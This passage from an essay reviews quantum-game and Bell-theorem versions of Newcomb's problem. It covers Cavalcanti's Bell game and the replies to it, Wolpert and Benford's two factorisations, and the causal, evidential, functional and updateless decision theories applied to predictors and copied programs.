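Even if the equilibrium were valid, it would be unclear which game it solves. In *Classical Rules in Quantum Games* (2002), van Enk and Pike argued that "if you change the rules, you change the game". They contrasted quantum games with Shor's quantum algorithm, which solves the same factoring problem a classical computer would face. Eisert and colleagues had instead given the prisoners an entangled state and a third move. Anyone can add that move to the payoff table and play the new game without quantum mechanics. For Newcomb's problem, deleting the bit flip from the table above leaves a three-by-three game that two people could play with cards, with an equilibrium where both choose the phase-flip card.

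Eisert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that players could telephone a judge but would have to transmit four real numbers, whereas the quantum version needs only two qubits. They added that no local hidden variable model reproduces the scheme's probabilities. Van Enk and Pike answered that efficiency does not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, and that distant correlations play no part when the referee brings both qubits together for the final measurement.

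Later replies focused on the claim that a classical table captures the quantum game. Vyas and Benjamin proposed a strategy whose payoffs they said no classical version could match. Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, objected that their table combined payoffs from two different entangled states, and so from two different games. Frackiewicz (2020) made a better argument in *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*. He added one quantum move to the prisoner's dilemma and found equilibria in the three-by-three table in which the defector gets 4. If players may also make moves partway between cooperating and defecting, one of those moves earns 5 and the equilibria disappear. A short table can therefore misrepresent the quantum game, but this doesn't show that the quantum game solves the classical one.

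The most sympathetic assessment is in *Quantum games*, a review of the field by Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018). They regard the quantum prisoner's dilemma as a legitimate extension of the original game, comparable to two extensions that game theorists accept. One is mixed strategies, which also go beyond a game's original moves. The other is mediated communication, in which an honest referee passes information between players who still pursue their own interests. Khan and colleagues leave open whether classical advice could do everything that entanglement does.

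This is a reasonable defence of quantum game theory, but the extension removes the features that make Newcomb's problem difficult. If Predictor has used the phase flip, the player can still produce any of the four combinations of box contents and choice, as the last column of the table shows. For example, doing nothing empties the box, and a phase flip fills it. The player's move affects the contents because the referee acts on both qubits afterwards. CDT and EDT do not conflict here because this influence is causal, and the dominance argument fails because its premise that the contents are already settled is false.

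Nozick's onlooker, who can see into the box, would disrupt the game. *Quantum game theory and the complexity of approximating quantum Nash equilibria* (2021) states that in quantum information theory, a classical participant normally destroys the superposition of any system it handles. If the onlooker measures Predictor's qubit before step 3, mutual phase flips lead to α or γ with equal probability, and the player's average payoff falls from $1,000,000 to $500,500.

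Predictor has also changed, since it learns nothing about the player before it moves, and its forecast is right only if the two operations happen to suit each other. Nozick's Predictor has no stake in the money, but this one gets its highest payoff, $1,001,000, for wrongly forecasting two-boxing. Rewarding Predictor for accuracy instead would not help, because the bit flip would cause the same problem. *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games* (2011) explains that a player who knows the other's move can choose a reply that produces any probabilities over the four outcomes, so definite moves can be in equilibrium only if one outcome is best for both. No outcome would be, because the player does best when the forecast is wrong and Predictor would be rewarded for getting it right.

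### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that Newcomb's own rules don't specify a single game, which matters if changing the rules changes the game. They argue that this can be shown without quantum mechanics. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who gave "why fight a God-like being?" as his reason for preferring to take only the opaque box.

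Let y be the player's choice and g Predictor's forecast. There are two ways to factor their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g)

Wolpert and Benford assign the first to a character called Fearful and the second to one called Realist. Each maximises expected payoff correctly, but in a different game. In Fearful's game, Predictor fixes P(g | y), the chance of each forecast given the choice, and the player sets P(y). If the forecasts are perfect, the player should one-box and collect the million. In Realist's game, Predictor fixes P(g), and the player sets P(y | g), which must be the same for both forecasts because the player doesn't know which one Predictor made. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more whatever P(g) is.

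The two games are incompatible. Suppose that Predictor is right 90 percent of the time about both choices, and that the player chooses by tossing a coin. The player then one-boxes in 90 percent of the cases where Predictor forecast one-boxing, but in only 10 percent of the cases where it forecast two-boxing. This violates Realist's assumption that the choice is independent of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that for any accuracy above one half, the assumption can hold only if the player is certain to one-box or certain to two-box. The proof doesn't depend on the player's or Predictor's payoffs.

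They call Predictor's accuracy irrelevant for the same reason. Although accuracy doesn't affect the incompatibility, it still matters to the choice. At 50.02 percent accuracy, taking two boxes has the higher expected payoff by Fearful's own calculation.

A more serious objection is that both factorisations hold for every joint distribution. In the coin-tossing example, the two matching combinations each have probability 0.45 and the other two each have 0.05, and either formula reproduces those numbers. The games differ only in what the player can set while the rest stays fixed. That looks like a question about causation, a concept Wolpert and Benford say they can do without. They present their analysis as unchanged if the "prediction" comes after the choice. Yet they concede in footnotes that, in causal language, Fearful's choice influences the forecast, and that an ordinary game with this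 feature would have Predictor move second, contrary to Newcomb's rules. A causal theorist can reply that those rules did specify which game is being played, and that they exclude Fearful's.

Realist's game doesn't fit the story well either, because it leaves no room for a Predictor that reliably tells one-boxers from two-boxers. The usual explanation of such reliability involves a third variable d, the player's disposition at the time of the forecast, which influences both the forecast and the choice:

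P(d, g, y) = P(d) P(g | d) P(y | d)

The forecast and the choice are then correlated, although neither causes the other. Wolpert and Benford's two-variable models omit this possibility. It also undermines their claim that Newcomb's question has a unique correct answer once the game is specified, because causal and evidential theorists can agree on every probability in the three-variable model and still disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice.

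## Cavalcanti's Bell game and the debate over causal decision theory

When a third variable influences both the forecast and the choice, causal and evidential theorists average over it in different ways. The physicist Eric Cavalcanti noticed that the causal average has the same form as a local hidden variable model, which explains correlations between distant particles by shared prior causes. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations that no such model can reproduce, and experiments have confirmed them. Cavalcanti presented the idea in a 2008 talk at the Perimeter Institute, *Newcomb's problem and Bell's theorem*. He gave the full argument in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), which a philosophy journal published in 2010.

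Cavalcanti kept Newcomb's problem as Nozick had described it, without adding qubits or new moves. He asked whether causal decision theory is a good guide to betting on entangled particles. Some physicists regard quantum probabilities as nothing more than the bets a rational agent would accept. Their view would be in difficulty if rational agents had to give causal beliefs priority over those probabilities.

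### Two averages

Let λ stand for everything that causally matters to an outcome O and lies outside the agent's influence. For an act A, the two theories use these probabilities:

EDT: P(O | A) = Σ P(λ | A) P(O | A, λ)

CDT: P꜀(O | A) = Σ P(λ) P(O | A, λ)

The causal theorist ignores whatever the act reveals about λ, which in Newcomb's problem includes the player's disposition.

Now suppose that two experimenters far apart choose measurements A and B and get results a and b. A local hidden variable model gives

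P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(λ) P(a | A, λ) P(b | B, λ)

This formula assumes that λ is independent of the choice of measurements and that, given λ, neither result depends on anything at the other site. Cavalcanti points out that CDT makes both assumptions about Newcomb's problem, because it weights each λ by P(λ) whatever the player chooses and treats the contents of the box as independent of the choice once λ is given. In 1964 John Bell proved that no model that makes both assumptions can match every prediction of quantum mechanics.

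### The game

Alice, in Amsterdam, faces a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. When she presses a button, a marble of that colour comes out, marked +1 or −1, and the box then stops working. Bob, a game-show host in Brisbane, has a matching row. Alice's friend Charlie presses buttons there at random, at the same moments as Alice. For each matching pair of boxes Bob multiplies the two numbers, and he averages the products separately for each combination of colours. With a for Alice's marbles, b for Charlie's, and r and g for the colours, he calculates

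F = ⟨aᵣbᵣ⟩ + ⟨aᵣb₉⟩ + ⟨a₉bᵣ⟩ − ⟨a₉b₉⟩

where the subscript 9 stands for green. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or she can play. If she plays, she gets $1,000,000 if F exceeds 2.8 and nothing otherwise.

Suppose that every box already holds a red and a green marble with fixed numbers. For one pair of boxes, the sum can be rearranged as

aᵣ(bᵣ + b₉) + a₉(bᵣ − b₉)

Charlie's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. This limit holds only if the button presses are independent of the numbers. If they aren't, each of the four averages comes from a differently selected group of boxes, and F could be anything from −4 to 4.

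Entangled particles can raise F above 2. For a suitable pair, the average product of the results is the cosine of the angle between the two measurement directions. Suppose Alice's buttons measure at 0° (red) and 90° (green), and Charlie's at 45° (red) and −45° (green). The green-green angle is then 135°, with cosine −0.707, and the other three angles are 45°, with cosine 0.707. Adding the three equal cosines and subtracting the green-green one gives F = 4 × 0.707, or about 2.828, so with enough boxes Alice almost always wins.

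Bob says the boxes come from a common source that foresaw which buttons people would press and printed the numbers accordingly. Alice has seen nearly everyone who plays this game win. But if she follows CDT and believes Bob, she reasons that the numbers are already fixed and her presses can't alter them. Her causal estimate of F is at most 2, so she takes the $1,000. More winners would not change her mind, because Bob's story already explains why they win.

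### Four accounts of the correlations

A physicist would not have to believe Bob. Cavalcanti considers four causal accounts of the quantum correlations. All four fit the same statistics, so repeating the experiment can't show which is correct.

| Hypothesis | What it holds | Causal estimate of F | CDT's advice, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlations | The correlations are real, but nothing causes them | At most 2 | Refuse |
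| Nonlocal causation | A measurement influences the distant result, as in Bohmian mechanics | 2.828 | Play |
| Superdeterminism | Prior causes link the particles to the experimenters' choices | At most 2 | Refuse |
| Retrocausality | The choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state | 2.828 | Play |

Bob describes superdeterminism, a hypothesis few physicists take seriously because it requires what looks like a conspiracy between particles and people. Cavalcanti justified the first row by reasoning that anyone who calls the correlations acausal presumably still thinks an act has effects only where a light signal could reach. He was less sure of this row than of the superdeterminism row.

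### How much credence CDT needs to refuse

Cavalcanti argued that Alice needn't believe any of this firmly. Let ε be her total credence in the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Her causal estimate of F is then at most

2ε + 2.828(1 − ε)

which is below 2.828 for any ε above zero. Bob can set the winning line between the two numbers, and Cavalcanti concluded that CDT would then tell Alice to refuse.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because Alice is not paid according to the average. In the causal calculation, F is about 2 or less if one of the local hypotheses holds, and she gets nothing; otherwise F is about 2.828 and she gets the million. Her causal expected payoff from playing is therefore about (1 − ε) × $1,000,000, so under CDT she should play rather than take a sure $1,000 unless ε exceeds 0.999.

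Raising the sure payment repairs the argument. At ε = 0.01, playing has a causal expected payoff of about $990,000, so CDT recommends taking a sure $995,000 instead. EDT still recommends playing if there are enough boxes to make bad luck unlikely. With about 90,000 pairs, the quantum value would be three standard errors above 2.8, and the expected payoff of playing under EDT would be about $998,650.

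| ε | Highest average F | Causal payoff from playing | CDT offered $1,000 | CDT offered $995,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.828 | $1,000,000 | Play | Play |
| 0.01 | 2.820 | $990,000 | Play | Refuse |
| 0.05 | 2.787 | $950,000 | Play | Refuse |
| 0.9995 | 2.000 | $500 | Refuse | Refuse |

So there is a conflict for every nonzero ε, but its size depends on ε. The sure payment must be between (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 and $1,000,000, so according to EDT, Alice loses less than ε × $1,000,000 by taking it. If ε, her credence, is one in a million, she loses less than a dollar.

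One of the referees of Cavalcanti's paper objected by asking whether an agent must also consider the possibility that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti replied that not drinking it is just as likely to do so, and that the two possibilities cancel. *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that there is no ground for assuming the two probabilities are equal. The tea case also differs from the Bell game in that even a tiny credence can matter when the loss would be enormous, whereas the Bell game has a fixed prize.

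Cavalcanti also noted that a causal theorist could accept the advice, as David Lewis had accepted that two-boxers end up poorer. Agents' bets would then reveal their beliefs about the causes behind quantum mechanics, although no experiment can reveal those causes. In the repaired game, the smallest sure payment that an agent prefers to playing would give 1 − ε directly.

### The replies

Joseph Berkovitz had proposed a quantum version of Newcomb's problem in his Cambridge doctoral thesis of 1995, which Cavalcanti learned of only after writing his own paper. Berkovitz's agent believes that the particles carry fixed instructions unrelated to her choice of measurement. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, wanted a more realistic case than this, since Bell's theorem shows that the agent's belief is false. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who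 drew attention to such correlations in 1935.)

Ahmed and Caulton also reject Cavalcanti's derivation, although they share his low opinion of CDT. Alice controls only her own buttons, so Charlie's presses are part of the state of the world for her, and CDT lets her use any correlation between them and the numbers in the boxes. Cavalcanti discards that correlation along with the one involving her own presses.

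CDT's advice can depend on whose presses the source predicted. If it predicted only Charlie's, it could still produce the quantum statistics by printing one distribution of numbers for the boxes where he will press red and another for those where he will press green. Alice's presses would be independent of the numbers, so her causal probabilities would equal the quantum ones and CDT would advise her to play. If the source predicted only Alice's presses, CDT would have her ignore the correlation between her presses and the numbers, on which the quantum statistics would depend, and the limit of 2 would return. Cavalcanti's conclusion therefore needs a more specific hypothesis than superdeterminism in general. His story comes close to supplying one, since Bob tells Alice that the boxes predict what she will press.

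Ahmed and Caulton's own argument needs only one agent. Two detectors each have three settings and display "yes" or "no". They always agree when they are on the same setting, and they agree a quarter of the time when they are on different settings. If the particles carried fixed answers for all three settings, at least two answers would be the same, so agreement across the three pairs of different settings would average at least one third. Ahmed and Caulton find that CDT conflicts with the quantum statistics on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, all of which treat some correlation as acausal. They then extend the argument to anyone who gives any of the three nonzero credence. They concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces the conflict.

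Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes a simple form of the bet from Ahmed's 2014 book. The agent picks two different settings, then bets on agreement, for a prize of $2, or on disagreement, for $1. Under the quantum probabilities, a bet on agreement is worth $0.50 and a bet on disagreement is worth $0.75. If the chances obey Bell's limit, some bet on agreement is always worth at least as much as any bet on disagreement, and CDT would endorse that bet on agreement.

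Schwarz sees no reason for a causal theorist to use those chances. Quantum mechanics supplies its own chances, and CDT recommends the same bet as EDT when it uses them. Ahmed wants the chances in CDT to measure causal influence, but Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance does so. Suppose both detectors were on the same setting and the run is over, but you don't know the result. Buying a bet on agreement does not influence the outcome, yet it would be odd to put the chance of agreement at one half when the detectors have already agreed.

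Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reach a similar conclusion. Harper helped develop CDT in the 1970s, and he and his co-authors hold that it was always about what depends on what in nature, with causes as the most familiar example. On this view, entanglement is a lawful dependence that CDT can use, whether or not it is called causal. They add that an evidential theorist who accepted Ahmed and Caulton's restrictions on chance would lose the same bets. They also consider it unfair to build Bell's assumptions into CDT, as Cavalcanti did.

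This answer is convincing for acausal correlations but weaker for superdeterminism. Ahmed and Caulton had suggested that the relevant chances might vary from run to run, each obeying Bell's limit, while the long-run frequencies break it. Koberinski and colleagues answer that an average of such chances must also obey the limit, provided the runs at each setting are a fair sample, which superdeterminism denies. They also appeal to the Kochen–Specker theorem, which rules out fixed values that are the same whichever measurement is made. A superdeterminist can reply that the values are not the same, because they are correlated with the future choice of measurement.

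Under superdeterminism, Cavalcanti's conflict still arises in the version where the source tracks Alice's presses. But that version is Newcomb's problem with the source as Predictor, so it gives a committed two-boxer no new reason to change their mind. One commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar point, writing that quantum mechanics gives a causal theorist no new support for Predictor's ability.

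The game avoids one common objection to Newcomb-type problems. According to the "tickle defence", agents who know their own beliefs and desires already know whatever a predictor could have used, so their choice gives them no further evidence. Alice can't know the hidden variables in this way. If she could, Cavalcanti argues, she could use them to send signals faster than light.

### Predicting a program by running a copy

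Cavalcanti also answered the argument about the friend who can see into the opaque box. He replied that the friend would advise two-boxing whatever was in it, so the advice gives the player no information. In a Newcomb problem, the player must not learn the prediction, since even a simple machine that learned it could follow the rule "do the opposite of what I was predicted to do".

Cavalcanti then turned to artificial agents. Anyone can predict a program by running another copy of it with the same inputs. He credited Aaronson's 2005 blog post with an argument for one-boxing based on such simulation. He wrote that a company that expected its programs to face such predictions would clearly build them to follow EDT. A causal theorist can agree, because the company chooses the program before anyone copies it. Its choice therefore causes both the forecast and the later action, as the player's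 intention did in the 2002 quantum game.

It is harder to say what the program itself should do. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, and that the player then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. CDT would recommend one-boxing, because the simulated player's choice causes the box to be filled. Suppose the program gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares only about what the original receives. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the program is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original, for an average advantage of $499,500. Neal thinks CDT is right to recommend two boxes when Predictor relies instead on statistics about similar people.

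Researchers in agent foundations, who study how an ideal artificial agent should reason, developed theories in which copied programs are central. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* extends the causal diagrams of CDT to include computations. The player's choice and Predictor's forecast can then both depend on the result of one computation, and the player chooses as if setting that result. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best consequences. Agents who follow either theory take one box.

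Cavalcanti's evidential program does the same, but for another reason. It treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy did, whereas a functional agent reasons that the two programs compute the same thing. The difference matters in his example of Fred, who likes smoking. A gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Fred's chance of cancer is 20 percent given that he smokes and 2 percent given that he doesn't. He values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100, so under EDT smoking has an expected utility of −19 and abstaining −2. CDT recommends smoking, and so does functional decision theory, since the gene isn't running a copy of his reasoning. (Defenders of EDT can reply with the tickle defence, that Fred's craving is already evidence of the gene and his choice adds none.) Functional decision theory has no clear verdict on the Bell game, because superdeterminism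 links the particles to Alice's presses without specifying that anything computed her decision.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy using the beliefs it had before making any observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) includes a variant of Newcomb's problem where this matters. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if it forecasts that the player will take one box on seeing it. A player who would treat the visible million as settled would take both boxes, so a reliable predictor will not supply it. An updateless agent adopts the policy of taking one box and finds the million. The variant also avoids the problem raised by Cavalcanti's rule-breaking machine, because the predictor forecasts only what the player would do on seeing a full box.

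### Quantum coins against a predictor

Programs that one can copy are predictable, but a program with access to a quantum random number generator need not be. The LessWrong post *Cheating Omega* describes a player who tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both come up tails. Omega, as the post calls Predictor, can't foresee the tosses. If it backs the likelier choice, it forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, and the player expects

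0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,250

which is $250 more than one-boxing pays. As the chance of taking both boxes rises towards one half, the payoff approaches $1,000,500. Omega's accuracy meanwhile falls to 75 percent with two coins, and towards 50 percent at the limit.

The scheme works only if the player is bound to act on the coin tosses. Neal points out that a player who has settled on such odds can deduce the prediction. Once the player knows that the opaque box is full, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes without tossing the coins, and a predictor who foresaw this would leave the opaque box empty.

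Commenters proposed other rules for Omega. One cited Nozick's rule against players who randomise, which Neal considers unmotivated and compares to punishing players who use logarithms. Another suggestion was to fill the box only for players whose chance of one-boxing exceeds 99.95 percent, which would cut the gain from randomising to less than 50 cents. Omega could also reduce the money in proportion to the player's chance of two-boxing, in which case the two-coin player would expect $750,250 and would do better to one-box for certain. Aaronson's rule, which fills the box with a probability equal to the player's chance of one-boxing, gives the same average. Neal observes that this rule preserves the original dispute, since EDT recommends one-boxing with certainty and CDT two-boxing with certainty.

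One commenter had Omega entangle the contents of the box with the coins, so that the million appears if at least one coin lands heads, which again gives $750,250. The post's author objected that Omega would need access to the coins beforehand, and that a box whose contents changed after the choice would make the problem a simple exchange. The suggestion resembles the matched qubits in Piotrowski and Sładkowski's game, but the commenter did not mention that game. The philosophical papers on the Bell game by Cavalcanti, by Ahmed and Caulton, and by Koberinski and colleagues also cite neither Meyer's coin game nor the quantum versions of Newcomb's problem by Piotrowski and Sładkowski and by Chi and Jeong.
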